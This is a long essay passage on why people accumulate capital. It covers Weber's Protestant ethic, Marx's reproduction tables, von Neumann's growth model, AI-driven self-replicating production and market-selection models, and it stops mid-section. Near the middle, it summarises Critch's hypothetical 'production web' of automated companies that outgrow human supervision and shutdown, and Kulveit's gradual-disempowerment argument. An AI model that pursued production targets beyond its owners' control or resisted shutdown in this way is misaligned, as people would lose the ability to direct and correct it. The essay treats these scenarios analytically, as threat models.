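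A steward must account for every penny, so he may not spend freely on his own pleasure. A clothier who follows this advice has to keep working and take the better bargain, but he may not spend the gains on fine clothes or the theatre, so he will probably put much of the money into more cloth. Weber calls the result "accumulation of capital through ascetic compulsion to save", and he admits that nobody can measure exactly how strong the influence was.

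The argument has a gap, because the clothier could also give the money away. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. A congregation that fully obeyed the third instruction would accumulate nothing. So the argument works only if believers gave away less than they saved.

A Puritan clothier might reinvest for forty years, just as a pure accumulator would, but his final ends would be to glorify God and to be sure of his own salvation. Weber reports that the Puritans condemned the pursuit of riches for their own sake and accepted wealth only as the fruit of work in a calling. No sum of money can settle for good whether the clothier is saved, so there is no sum at which he should stop. Hobbes also traced endless acquisition to insecurity, but about other people rather than salvation.

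This religious form of accumulation was not stable. Wesley feared that religion would always produce industry and frugality, which would produce riches, and that riches would produce pride and love of the world. Weber compared this to the history of monasteries, where strict discipline created wealth that then threatened the discipline. He found the most sincere Puritans among small tradesmen and farmers on their way up, while those already rich, even among the Quakers, often abandoned the old ideals. Marx's Manchester manufacturers followed a similar course, living plainly at first and later buying carriages.

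### The iron cage and the limits of selection

Weber argues that by the time religious belief faded, the economy could run without it: "The Puritan wanted to work in a calling; we are forced to do so." Baxter had said that concern for worldly goods should lie on a saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber replies, in Talcott Parsons's translation, that "fate decreed that the cloak should become an iron cage".

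In Chapter 2, Weber explains that people are born into an economic order that no individual can alter and that forces them to follow its rules. A manufacturer who goes against those rules for long enough goes out of business, and a worker who cannot or will not adapt loses his job. In this way, Weber writes, capitalism "educates and selects the economic subjects which it needs". He says explicitly that modern capitalism can continue without people consciously accepting Franklin's maxims.

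Weber then points out that selection cannot explain how a way of life began. Before it could win, it had to originate somewhere, "and not in isolated individuals alone", but as something whole groups shared. He argues that in some places the attitude existed before there was a capitalist economy to reward it. People complained about calculating profit-seekers in New England as early as 1632. Preachers, graduates, craftsmen and small farmers had settled New England for religious reasons. Capitalism remained far less developed in the colonies that became the Southern states, even though large capitalists had founded them as business ventures.

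Weber makes a similar comparison between Florence and Pennsylvania. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, Florence was the capital market for the great powers of Europe, but moralists there at best tolerated the pursuit of profit. In Franklin's Pennsylvania, money was so scarce that trade risked falling back into barter, yet people regarded pursuing profit as a duty. These cases are evidence against the view that ideas about money merely reflect economic conditions. They are weaker evidence that religion was the cause, since New England and the South also differed in climate, crops and the use of slave labour.

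Weber's story of the putters-out suggests that a group may not be necessary. Their comfortable routine ended when a young man from one of the families chose his weavers carefully, supervised them strictly, visited customers himself and sold large quantities at low prices. In some cases known to Weber, the change began with a few thousand in capital borrowed from relatives. The successful firms reinvested their profits, and merchants who would not follow had to close. The innovator faced mistrust and even hatred, and he needed unusual strength of character to keep the confidence of customers and workers. He may have owed that character to a religious community, but the example does not show that he did.

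Some merchants became frugal because they "did not wish to consume but to earn", while others preferred the old life and cut their spending only because they had to. Both kinds could survive if they kept their prices low. Competition in this trade could therefore favor reinvestment, but wanting to reinvest for its own sake may have given merchants no further advantage.

Weber also considers how the businessmen of his own day would explain why they were never satisfied. Some might say that they were providing for their children and grandchildren. He doubts that this explains much, because the merchants in the tavern had children too. He thinks it would be more accurate for them to say that constant work had become a necessary part of their lives. Others wanted power and recognition, and in the United States the pursuit of wealth often became a kind of sport. Someone who needs to be busy or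 wants to win has a final end other than capital, so this accumulation has motivational dependence even without religion.

### Franklin's retirement

Franklin himself did not live as a pure accumulator. In 1748, at 42, he handed the running of his printing business to his partner David Hall and lived on his share of the profits while he turned to electrical experiments and public life. In his notes, Weber dates most of the maxims to that same year, including the advice to a young tradesman that time is money.

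Weber knew that Franklin was a philanthropist, and he replied to Brentano that the puzzle was how such a man could write these sentences in the tone of a moralist. A simple answer is that Franklin thought thrift and hard work were good for a young man with little money, as they had been for him. A passage from the *Autobiography* that Weber quotes in a note supports this answer. Franklin says he came to see truth, sincerity and integrity as vital "to the felicity of life", and that revelation "had indeed no weight with me as such". He recommends these virtues because they make people happier, a motive that Weber says is completely absent from this ethic.

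Because Franklin retired, he can no longer serve as an example of someone whose final end was the growth of capital. His retirement does not refute the claim that people preached a duty to increase capital. His maxims are good evidence of what people praised, though weaker evidence of what they wanted. Baxter condemned getting rich in order to live without care, but he would not necessarily have objected to Franklin's retirement, since Franklin was never idle.

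### Did Protestants save more and grow richer?

Weber took his figures on religion and wealth from a study of Baden, in south-west Germany, by his pupil Martin Offenbacher. In 1895, Protestants there had 954,000 marks of taxable capital per 1,000 people and Catholics had 589,000. The two groups also differed in ways other than religion, so these figures cannot establish that religion caused the gap. The data also contain mistakes, including a row in the accompanying table on schools that adds up to 109 per cent.

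Becker and Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), compared all 452 counties of Prussia in the 1870s and 1880s. Since a region's wealth might have influenced whether it became Protestant, they used only the differences in religion predicted by distance to Wittenberg, the city where Luther taught. The Reformation spread from there, and distance from the city was unrelated to where universities, schools and trading cities stood before 1517. The Protestant share fell by 9.5 percentage points with each additional 100 kilometres from Wittenberg.

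Becker and Woessmann estimated that literacy was 18.9 percentage points higher in an all-Protestant county than in an all-Catholic one, and that income tax payments were 0.59 marks higher per person. The average payment was about 2 marks. They explain the gap by schooling. Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, so Protestant towns built schools, and people who learned to read scripture could also use that skill at work.

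To test whether a work ethic explained any of the income gap, *Was Weber Wrong?* subtracted the income that literacy would account for, under a range of assumptions about how much literacy was worth. On one plausible assumption, the gap fell to 0.17 marks, which could not be distinguished from zero. But the 95 per cent confidence interval reached 0.61 marks, more than the original gap. So literacy may explain the whole gap, or Protestant habits of work and saving may also have had a large effect. A comment from the research centre CREMA, also entitled *Was Weber Wrong?*, objects that the paper leaves open whether a specifically Protestant work ethic existed at all.

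Over a longer period, even the economic advantage is hard to find. Cantoni's *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation* (2015) measures economic development by the populations of 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900. It compares growth after 1517 in cities that became Protestant with growth in cities that stayed Catholic. Local rulers usually chose their subjects' religion, so the citizens had not sorted themselves by their attitude to money.

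In the 2013 working paper, Cantoni estimates that Protestant cities were on average about 2 per cent larger after the Reformation, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main estimates for individual years are consistent with an advantage of at most 22 to 49 per cent, depending on the year. For comparison, earlier research on European cities found that an Atlantic port made a city two to three times as large. Cantoni also tested 21 Calvinist cities separately, because Weber's theory applies most directly to them, and again found no substantial effect, though the group is small.

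These results may be compatible with those from Prussia. Literacy is probably worth more in an industrial economy than in farming, so Protestant schooling might have brought economic gains only in the nineteenth century. Cantoni's estimates do turn positive towards the end of that century, though they remain small and uncertain. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, Dittmar and Meisenzahl found that cities that adopted the Reformation's new public institutions were at least 25 per cent larger in 1800 than similar cities that did not. Once they controlled for these institutions, Protestant religion made no difference to growth.

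All these studies measure prosperity, which is only indirect evidence about thrift. Kersting, Wohnsiedler and Wolf's *Weber Revisited* (2020) examined saving itself in late nineteenth-century Prussia and rejected Weber's "ascetic compulsion to save". It found that income, savings and literacy differed between Germans and Poles, not between Protestants and Catholics. The literacy finding also casts doubt on the schooling explanation, because Polish-speaking areas were largely Catholic and an ethnic gap could be mistaken for a religious one. Becker and Woessmann had allowed for the provinces with many Polish speakers and still found higher literacy among Protestants, so the disagreement may depend on how finely researchers measure ethnicity.

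A defender of Weber can reply that this evidence covers the wrong Protestants and the wrong period. Weber wrote mainly about Calvinists and Puritan sects, whereas 94 per cent of Prussian Protestants were Lutherans shortly before the Lutheran and Calvinist churches merged in 1817. He also thought that developed capitalism no longer needed religious belief, so he need not have expected a difference in saving by the 1870s. This is a reasonable defence of his account of capitalism's origins, but it also undermines his use of the 1895 Baden figures. It is weaker against Cantoni, who covers earlier centuries, although Cantoni measures city population, which does not show how much merchants reinvested.

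Even perfect records of saving would not show why people saved. Suppose a Calvinist weaver and a Catholic weaver each put aside a fifth of their income, the Calvinist to prove his faith and the Catholic to pay for his daughters' weddings. Their savings records would look the same. Even if the Calvinist saved twice as much, he might still be doing it for God. The studies test whether a religion made people richer or thriftier, not whether anyone held accumulation as a final end. Private letters, wills and decisions about when to retire would be better evidence on that question.

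Comparisons between Protestant and Catholic places also cannot show what would happen if everybody saved. Weber's young putter-out got ahead by selling directly to the final consumers and adapting his cloth to their wishes. He could live frugally and reinvest his profits because other people spent their money on cloth.

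## Models of production with no final consumer

If everybody were as thrifty as Weber's young putter-out, firms would have to sell almost all their output to other firms. Economists have argued since the 1890s about whether an economy could keep growing this way while final consumption shrank to nothing. If it could, accumulation would not depend causally on consumers, however pointless it might look. The argument began with a set of tables by Marx.

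### Marx's two departments

In *Capital Volume II*, Marx divides production into two departments. One makes means of production, or producer goods, such as coal, iron and looms, and the other makes consumer goods, such as bread and cloth. The value of each department's yearly output consists of the value of the means of production it used up, the wages it paid and the surplus-value left for the owners. One of Marx's examples follows, in units that could be millions of pounds.

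| Year and department | Means of production used up | Wages | Surplus-value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, producer goods | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Year 1, consumer goods | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 3,000 |
| Year 2, producer goods | 4,400 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 6,600 |
| Year 2, consumer goods | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Year 3, producer goods | 4,840 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 7,260 |
| Year 3, consumer goods | 1,760 | 880 | 880 | 3,520 |

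In the first year, the two departments need 5,500 of the 6,000 producer goods to replace what they have used up, which leaves 500 for expansion. The owners in the producer-goods department install 400 of these, and the owners in the consumer-goods department buy the other 100. Both groups also hire more workers to use the new equipment, for a total of 150 in wages. The existing workers buy 1,750 of the 3,000 consumer goods, the new workers buy 150, and the owners buy the remaining 1,100. All the goods are sold, and both departments start the next year with more capital.

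This works only if the departments trade in the right proportion. People in the producer-goods department buy consumer goods from the other department with their 1,000 of existing wages, 500 of owners' spending and 100 of new wages. The consumer-goods department buys 1,500 of replacements and 100 of new equipment, so each side buys 1,600 from the other. Nikolai Bukharin (1925) put this condition into symbols in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In a simplified notation, it is v + a + b = c + d, where v, a and b are the existing wages, owners' spending and new wages in the producer-goods department, and c and d are the replacements and new equipment in the consumer-goods department.

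In Marx's table, total capital rises by 60 per cent over five years, while the owners' consumption rises by only 34 per cent. Consumption can grow even while its share of output falls. If output grows by 10 per cent a year and the share consumed falls by 5 per cent a year, consumption still rises by 4.5 per cent a year. It shrinks towards nothing only if its share falls faster than output grows.

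### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky used Marx's tables to argue that the economy could keep growing even if consumption fell. He imagined machines replacing every worker except one, who tends them all while they make new machines and consumer goods for the owners. If the owners also decide to consume less, the economy makes fewer consumer goods and more means of production. Coal and iron then go into producing more coal and iron. Each year's expanded production uses up the increased output of the year before, until the minerals run out.

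Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like nonsense, and he was not predicting it. *The Theory of Capitalist Development* (Sweezy, 1970) quotes him explaining that the vanishing workforce was an arbitrary and unreal assumption, used to show that his theory held even in the extreme case. He did claim that no fall in consumption could leave goods unsold as long as industries expanded in the right proportions. He thought crises happened because each owner invests without knowing what the others are doing, so the proportions go wrong.

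Sweezy works out the conditions under which this holds in the tables. Suppose total consumption stays constant while owners keep investing. If workers and capital cannot move between departments, the consumer-goods department cannot expand its equipment, because people in the other department buy no more bread and cloth than before and so provide no extra income to pay for new machines. If workers can move, the consumer-goods department can replace some of its workers with machines and keep its output level, while the workers it releases make producer goods. The same reasoning yields a table in which consumption falls every year while total output rises.

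Sweezy objects that this proof is circular. Economists derive the condition for balanced growth by assuming that everything sells, so it follows from that assumption that everything sells when the condition holds. He is right that the table cannot show whether firms in a real market would find buyers, but it does show that it is logically possible for output to grow while consumption falls.

Some economists outside the Marxist debate reached the same view. In 1898 J. B. Clark wrote that capitalists determined to save all their income above a fixed amount would build mills to make more mills for ever. He thought this would cause no glut, though he called the case unreal. Frank Knight argued in 1936 that a population that decided to save its whole income could use all its productive capacity to build new capital goods.

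### What the critics showed

According to Sweezy, Marxist reviewers unanimously rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's theory. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy, replied that production "is and remains production for human consumption". He may be right about what makes production worthwhile, but his reply does not identify any point at which the production of coal and iron would stop. It is also awkward for a Marxist, because Marx had said that capitalists aim at expanding value, not at consumption. Sweezy accepts both statements and calls the conflict between them the fundamental contradiction of capitalism.

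Kautsky had a better argument about the evidence, which Rosa Luxemburg reports in *The Accumulation of Capital*. Tugan-Baranovsky had pointed out that in industrial countries the output of producer goods was growing faster than that of consumer goods. Kautsky explained this by the division of labour. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now help make a single shirt by supplying raw cotton, rails and steam engines. Most of these firms never sell anything to a consumer, but they all depend on somebody wanting the shirt. A country that specialises in steam engines may seem not to need consumers because its consumers live abroad.

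Burlamaqui (2025), in *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism*, cites the rapid growth of Japan before the Second World War, South Korea after 1961, Brazil from 1930 to 1980 and China from the 1980s as confirmation that accumulation creates its own markets. In each country, the state directed investment into industry and infrastructure. These cases are good evidence that investment can lead an economy for decades, but not that an economy can manage without consumers, since households at home and abroad bought much of what the new factories made.

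Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary, added that a growing share of machinery is not unique to capitalism. Suppose a machine takes 60 hours of labour to build and saves 100 hours, but the workers it replaces receive wages worth only 50 hours. A capitalist would keep the workers because they are cheaper, while a planned economy that wanted to save labour would build the machine. She therefore expected producer goods to grow even faster under socialism, where all production would serve human needs.

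In her main objection to Marx's tables, Luxemburg asks for whose sake production keeps expanding. It can't be for the owners' consumption, because they do not accumulate what they consume. She also denies that it is for the workers, since capitalists treat workers' consumption as a result of accumulation and never as its purpose. If the owners are the only buyers of the additional output, they are building machines to build more machines, which she calls an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". She concludes that real capitalism needs buyers outside the capitalist economy, and explains imperialism by the search for them.

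This argument combines the question of who buys the output with the question of what the output is for. In the table, the buyers are the other owners. The ironmaster buys coal with the money from his iron, and the mine owner buys iron with the money from her coal. These sales take place even if nobody can say what the coal and iron are ultimately for. Bukharin replied that an economic process need not serve anybody's purpose. Marxists believed, for example, that competition drives down the rate of profit, without supposing that it falls for anyone's sake.

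Luxemburg tried to find a flaw in the arithmetic. In one version of Marx's table, firms spend five times as much on means of production as on wages. She let this ratio rise to 6, 7 and 8 in successive years to represent improving technology. By the second year, the economy was 16 units short of producer goods and had 16 units too many consumer goods, and the gap widened to 45 and then 88. She argued that the owners could not correct this, because nobody can turn unsold cloth into a machine. That is true of cloth already woven, but the shortage arises only if investment stays within each department, and workers and capital could move into producer goods beforehand, as in Sweezy's version.

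So Luxemburg shows that the loop may be pointless and needs constant adjustment, but not that it is impossible. She is more persuasive when she criticises how Tugan-Baranovsky used his tables. She remarks that this kind of accumulation can continue for as long as the ink and paper last, and that he treated correct arithmetic as proof of how a real economy behaves.

Bukharin argues against Tugan-Baranovsky that coal and iron either go only into producing more coal and iron, or also go to machine works, railways and textile mills. In the second case, more machines eventually mean more cloth. If nobody buys the cloth, the mills stop ordering machines, the machine works stop ordering iron, and the whole chain collapses. This is the strongest argument in the debate, because real equipment is specialised and an owner cannot use idle looms to dig coal. Firms in any chain of production that ends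 in consumer goods therefore depend causally on consumers.

Bukharin thinks that this production has no economic meaning if the coal and iron never leave the loop, and that the single worker might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. This is his only objection to a closed loop. He agrees with Tugan-Baranovsky that general overproduction would be impossible in one, since too much iron would just mean too little coal.

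### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann developed his model without reference to this debate and first presented it at Princeton in 1932. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes an economy in which firms make goods from other goods. Each process turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others in one period, and doubling the inputs doubles the output. Labour and natural resources can expand without limit.

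Workers in this model consume only the necessities of life, and owners reinvest all the remaining income. A miner may enjoy his bread, but it counts only as an input to mining. If a machine did his job, its fuel and spare parts would replace the bread in the calculation.

Suppose a colliery uses 60 tons of coal and 40 tons of iron to produce 110 tons of coal, and an ironworks uses 40 tons of coal and 60 tons of iron to produce 110 tons of iron. Together they use 100 tons of each and end the year with 110 tons of each. They can therefore expand by 10 per cent next year, and again the year after. If coal and iron both cost £1 a ton, each firm spends £100 and takes in £110, so both capital and output grow by 10 per cent a year.

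Von Neumann proved that an economy with any number of goods and processes has at least one solution of this kind. In such a solution, all the processes in use expand at the same rate, no process earns more than the rate of interest, and firms leave loss-making processes idle. Any overproduced good has a price of zero. He also proved that the growth rate always equals the rate of interest, that the available techniques allow only one such rate, and that competition leads firms to use those techniques most efficiently. The economy may shrink rather than grow if the techniques are poor enough.

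This result is much more general than Tugan-Baranovsky's tables, and it proves that production without final consumption is logically consistent. But the proof avoids many of the difficulties his critics raised by assuming that every firm sells at the equilibrium price from the start and that labour is available in whatever quantity the firms need.

Later economists put the owners' consumption back in. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* sets out a version that Michio Morishima published in 1960, in which capitalists spend a fixed fraction of their profits. The effect is easiest to see with a single kind of machine. Suppose that each machine yields 1.10 machines a year, counting itself and allowing for wear, and that people consume a share *c* of this output. The yearly growth rate is then

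g = 1.10(1 − c) − 1.

If nobody consumes anything, *c* is 0 and the stock grows by 10 per cent a year. If people consume 5 per cent of the output, the stock grows by 4.5 per cent, and if they consume one-eleventh, it stays constant. At 20 per cent, it shrinks by 12 per cent a year. Over a century, one machine becomes about 13,800 if nobody consumes and about 82 if people consume 5 per cent. The arithmetic still works at *c* = 0, and growth is fastest there because consumption in this model only takes machines away.

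Bukharin would have disputed the yield of 1.10. A machine yields 1.10 machines only if someone runs it, and in a market economy owners run machines when they expect to sell the output. If half of the machines are looms and people stop buying cloth, the looms will stand idle and rust, and the average yield may fall below 1. The formula treats the yield as independent of the share consumed, which is reasonable for a loop of mines and ironworks but not for an economy built to supply shops.

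Such growth also could not continue forever. At 10 per cent a year, the stock of machines would increase almost 14,000-fold in a century, and Tugan-Baranovsky's minerals would eventually run out. But an economy that produced more and more physical goods for consumers would face the same limit.

### Who would keep the loop running?

A model can be consistent even if nobody has a reason to build what it describes. If the owner of the colliery wants to retire comfortably, she can sell her mine for a great deal of coal and iron, but the loop produces no food, houses or holidays. She can trade for those only if somebody outside the loop wants coal or iron. An owner with ordinary ends would therefore have little reason to join a completely closed loop and good reason to leave it.

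Such a loop therefore needs somebody or something else to direct it. The owners might want their firms to grow for growth's sake, as pure accumulators do. Salaried directors might also enforce a rule of reinvesting everything, but they would consume a little by spending their salaries, and the loop would depend on their wants to keep it going. The loop could run without depending on people's wants only if machines also made the decisions.

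The loop would also have to survive among people who want its resources for other purposes, such as farmers who might want the iron for ploughs or the land above the coal for wheat. Von Neumann's economy has no thieves, taxes or governments. In a real economy, police and courts protect the colliery's property, and the people who work in them need food. So even a loop that sells nothing to consumers may depend for its protection on people with ends of their own, unless it can defend itself or has become too useful for anyone to stop.

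### Machines that build machines

Human labour has so far kept economies well away from von Neumann's loop. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains why with the example of hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As hammers accumulate, each additional one earns less, while the people who can use them become more valuable. Accumulating capital therefore lowers its return and raises wages, which limits how far capital can grow on its own.

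They support this with a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already reproduce without much labour, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that substitution is difficult according to most estimates, but thinks it plausible that robots will make it easier.

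Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to remove this limit eventually. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because they could also do the work that earlier machines needed people for. Capital owners' share of income, historically 20 to 40 per cent in developed countries, would then rise towards 100 per cent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, similarly concludes that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, since machines could then replicate themselves.

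*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and assumes full automation but no other improvement in technology. If production were concentrated in the industries that matter most for self-replication, the economy could double in about a year, even after allowing for resource depletion and construction delays. In von Neumann's terms, each unit of capital would yield about 2 units a year instead of 1.10. The estimate is a maximum for what the supply chain could do, and doesn't account for what its owners would choose.

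A reader of *AI industrial takeoff*, a version of the same post, asks in a comment whether consumers could afford the products if robots drove down their wages. This is close to Luxemburg's question, and it matters if the robots make cars for households. But if they make more robots for robot factories, the factories are the customers, and low wages will not stop them from buying. This does not settle whether anyone will want to own such factories.

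Economists disagree about how soon production could do without workers, if it ever does. Jones and Tonetti find that growth remains constrained by the tasks that people still perform, because human labour improves slowly. For example, a factory that can make a robot in an hour gains little if a human inspector needs a week to approve it. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model firms that use data both to improve the tasks they have automated and to automate new ones. Even where automation eventually becomes complete, the share of tasks that people do declines slowly, following a power law. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, say, it would halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again.

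When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate as well, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run. People who live on wages would then buy a share of output that shrinks toward zero, but growth would not stop for lack of customers. Like von Neumann's result, this follows from the model's assumptions about production and does not test whether investors would keep investing.

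Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a way to measure how close an industry is to running without labour. Its network-adjusted private capital share is the fraction of spending on a good that ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If £30 of the price of a £100 motor goes to wages at the motor factory, the steelworks and the mine, the share is at most 70 per cent. A share close to 100 per cent throughout the robot industry would show that robots could make more robots with little human work, but production could still serve human wants, because owners could spend the income on themselves.

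Trammell and Patel imagine a future in which the owners spend some of their wealth, with quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. They expect wealth to concentrate among those who save most. Their economy could still serve people even if they consumed only a tiny share of its enormous output, since that share may be more than anyone consumes today.

Their forecast also depends on property remaining secure for generations, with few wars or spendthrift heirs to break up fortunes. The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that accumulation was self-correcting in the past but calls the terms of their argument absurd. According to thezvi, the argument implicitly assumes, among other things, that the world will go on supporting humanity after AI and robots can replace all labour. This is a serious objection to a forecast about human heirs, but it doesn't rule out machine-only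 production, which might continue without them.

### Companies that serve one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way a closed loop could begin without anyone wanting it. In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and the most automated companies outcompete the rest. They increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web. At first they still please customers and enrich shareholders, but their operations gradually become too fast and complicated for people to supervise, and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut down. Eventually, the companies use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as clean water and farmland.

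Critch's story addresses the problem of the retiring mine owner. Nobody has to found a closed loop, because each company has an ordinary reason to automate, such as a cheaper product or a rival's lower prices. The story also explains why people might protect the web at first, since they depend on it for food and power. But the story is hypothetical, and it requires the companies to keep investing after people have stopped benefiting. For that to happen, their software must pursue production targets that no longer depend on customers or shareholders. Competition alone does not guarantee this, because a company whose owners can still give orders may switch from making robots to making yachts.

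Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence even if no machine tries to seize power. For example, a town funded by taxes on its residents' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason would be weaker if automated factories paid nearly all its taxes.

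The economy's causal dependence on people has protected them as well as limited accumulation. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require final consumption to reach zero, because people could lose most of their influence while still buying food and clothes. Automation alone would not cause this loss. If people own the machines, they can spend the returns on whatever they like, and firms will have a reason to supply it. But they can keep doing so only while courts uphold their ownership and the machines, or the people who run them, operate as the owners direct.

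## Models of which investors and firms survive

Mines and ironworks could in principle supply one another without consumers, but somebody would have to keep reinvesting in them. Competition might select for owners who pursue capital as an end, by making people who reinvest everything richer than people who spend. Economists have modelled this kind of selection since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether markets remove people who make mistakes.

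### Profits made and profits sought

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that it hardly matters whether managers know how to maximize profit, because markets reward the profits firms actually make, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, where the award goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". A baker who wants to get rich, one who wants to feed her neighbours, and one who chose a busy street by accident all stay open if they cover their costs.

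In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms which happen to act like profit maximizers will prosper and expand, while the rest lose resources. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximize profit without asking what managers want. But even a profitable firm grows out of its own earnings only if its owners leave the money in the business.

Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, made this step explicit by tying a firm's growth to its retained earnings, the profits it keeps instead of paying out. In their model, prices stay fixed and every firm can use the same technology, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. Suppose two breweries start at the same size, and one earns 12 per cent a year on its capital while the other earns 8 per cent. If both keep all their profits, the first will be about twice as large as the second after 20 years. But if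 the first owner takes out half her profits and the second takes nothing, the less profitable brewery grows faster.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who believes firms maximize profits because selection favours those that do should model the selection itself. The economists who did so found that selection often does not favour the firms Friedman had in mind.

### Firms that pay out too much

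A firm that does the best it can for its owners may still not survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm with uncertain earnings that goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. They defined its profit as the expected value of its future payouts to its owners, with later payouts counting for less. Money kept in the firm protects it against bad years, but each extra pound is less useful than the last, so beyond some level the owners would rather have the money themselves.

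The best policy for the owners is to take nothing out while the firm's capital is below a certain level, say £1 million, and to take out everything above that level. The firm then never has more than £1 million to absorb losses, however well it has done. Dutta and Radner prove that a run of losses will eventually ruin such a firm, and that its expected lifetime is finite.

Firms that pay out less can survive forever. Suppose a firm starts with capital *y*, earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, and pays out a constant *w* a year. If *w* is less than *m*, the probability that it never fails is

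1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

A firm with £40,000 might earn £10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000. If it pays out £5,000 a year, it has a 63 per cent chance of lasting forever. If it pays out nothing, the chance rises to 86 per cent, and if it pays out £10,000 or more, it is sure to fail.

In Dutta and Radner's model, the firm most likely to survive never pays anything out to its investors, which makes it the corporate version of a pure accumulator. When it can choose among projects, it picks those with the highest average earnings relative to their variance, which need not be the ones that grow fastest. Dutta and Radner point out that a firm maximizing the present value of its earnings, rather than of its payouts, would also pay out nothing. They reject the present value of earnings as a definition of profit because the investors would never receive any return.

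A new firm needs investors' money, and they will not provide it without the market rate of return. In the model, the firms that can both pay this return and survive are unusually productive. Suppose such a firm could give investors £1.50 in present value for each pound they put in, but they require only £1.20. Its founder can pay them four-fifths of what a profit-maximizing firm would distribute, take nothing for herself and leave the rest in the business. As new firms keep entering, the long-lived ones accumulate while the profit maximizers fail, until profit maximizers are a negligible fraction of all firms.

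This result gives some support to the idea that firms accumulate more capital than their owners' interests require, but not to the idea that they accumulate without making any payouts. The founder also need not value capital for its own sake, since she may want her firm to outlive her. Dutta and Radner leave out competition for customers and takeovers, which could remove a manager who hoards too much. Their result fails if anyone can instantly copy the most productive firm, because investors would then fund only firms that maximize profit.

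### When efficient firms lose

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that compete for customers at prices that depend on the firms' output. Each owner decides how much of the firm's revenue to consume and how much to reinvest, and nobody can borrow or buy shares in another firm. If two owners are equally patient, the one whose firm consistently earns a lower return loses out, which is consistent with Friedman's claim. But if both firms maximize profit and earn similar returns in the long run, survival depends only on the owners' patience. A patient owner of a mediocre firm can drive out an impatient owner of a better one.

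A firm whose owner spends heavily can survive this competition if it is the only producer of a good that the accumulators need. As the firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the business is profitable again.

An example in the 2002 paper shows how efficient firms can lose. Its two goods could be bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. With the same amount of labour, firm A makes 100 frames and 10 pairs of wheels, B makes 5 and 100, C makes 90 and 15, and D makes 30 and 70. If A and B divided that labour in the right proportion, they could make 30 frames and 76 pairs of wheels, six more pairs than D makes. They could outproduce C in the same way, so an efficient economy would use only A and B.

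When A grows too large, there are too many frames and their price collapses, because hardly anyone wants a frame without wheels. A then loses much of its capital while B prospers, until there are too many wheels. C and D make a more even mix of the two, so these swings hurt them less. A firm that loses 60 per cent of its capital and then doubles what is left ends up with 80 per cent of what it had, whereas a firm that loses 10 per cent and then gains 12 per cent comes out slightly ahead. If customers are sufficiently unwilling to substitute one good for the other, C and D end up with all the capital. In simulations, a newcomer with A's better technology loses its money even if it starts with a third of the capital.

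The example assumes unusually strong links between the two goods and no capital market. If A and B merged, they would drive out C and D. With a capital market, investors who foresaw the next glut would move their money in advance. But the success of firms would then depend on the wealth of the investors who backed them, so it would matter which investors gained wealth.

### Bets that grow and bets that ruin

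John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how a gambler with favourable odds should bet to make his money grow as fast as possible over many rounds. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a correct bet doubles the stake. If the gambler bets a share *f* of his money on heads each time, the expected logarithm of his growth is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* is 0.2, and his money then grows by about 2 per cent per toss in the long run. Logarithms are the right measure because gains and losses multiply. For example, a gambler who loses half his money must double the rest to get back to where he began.

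A gambler who wants the highest expected amount of money should instead bet everything every time. Starting with £100, he will have £619 on average after ten tosses, compared with £148 for the Kelly gambler. But that average comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of having £102,400 and a 99.4 per cent chance of having nothing. If 1,000 people bet this way, on average fewer than one will have any money left after 14 tosses.

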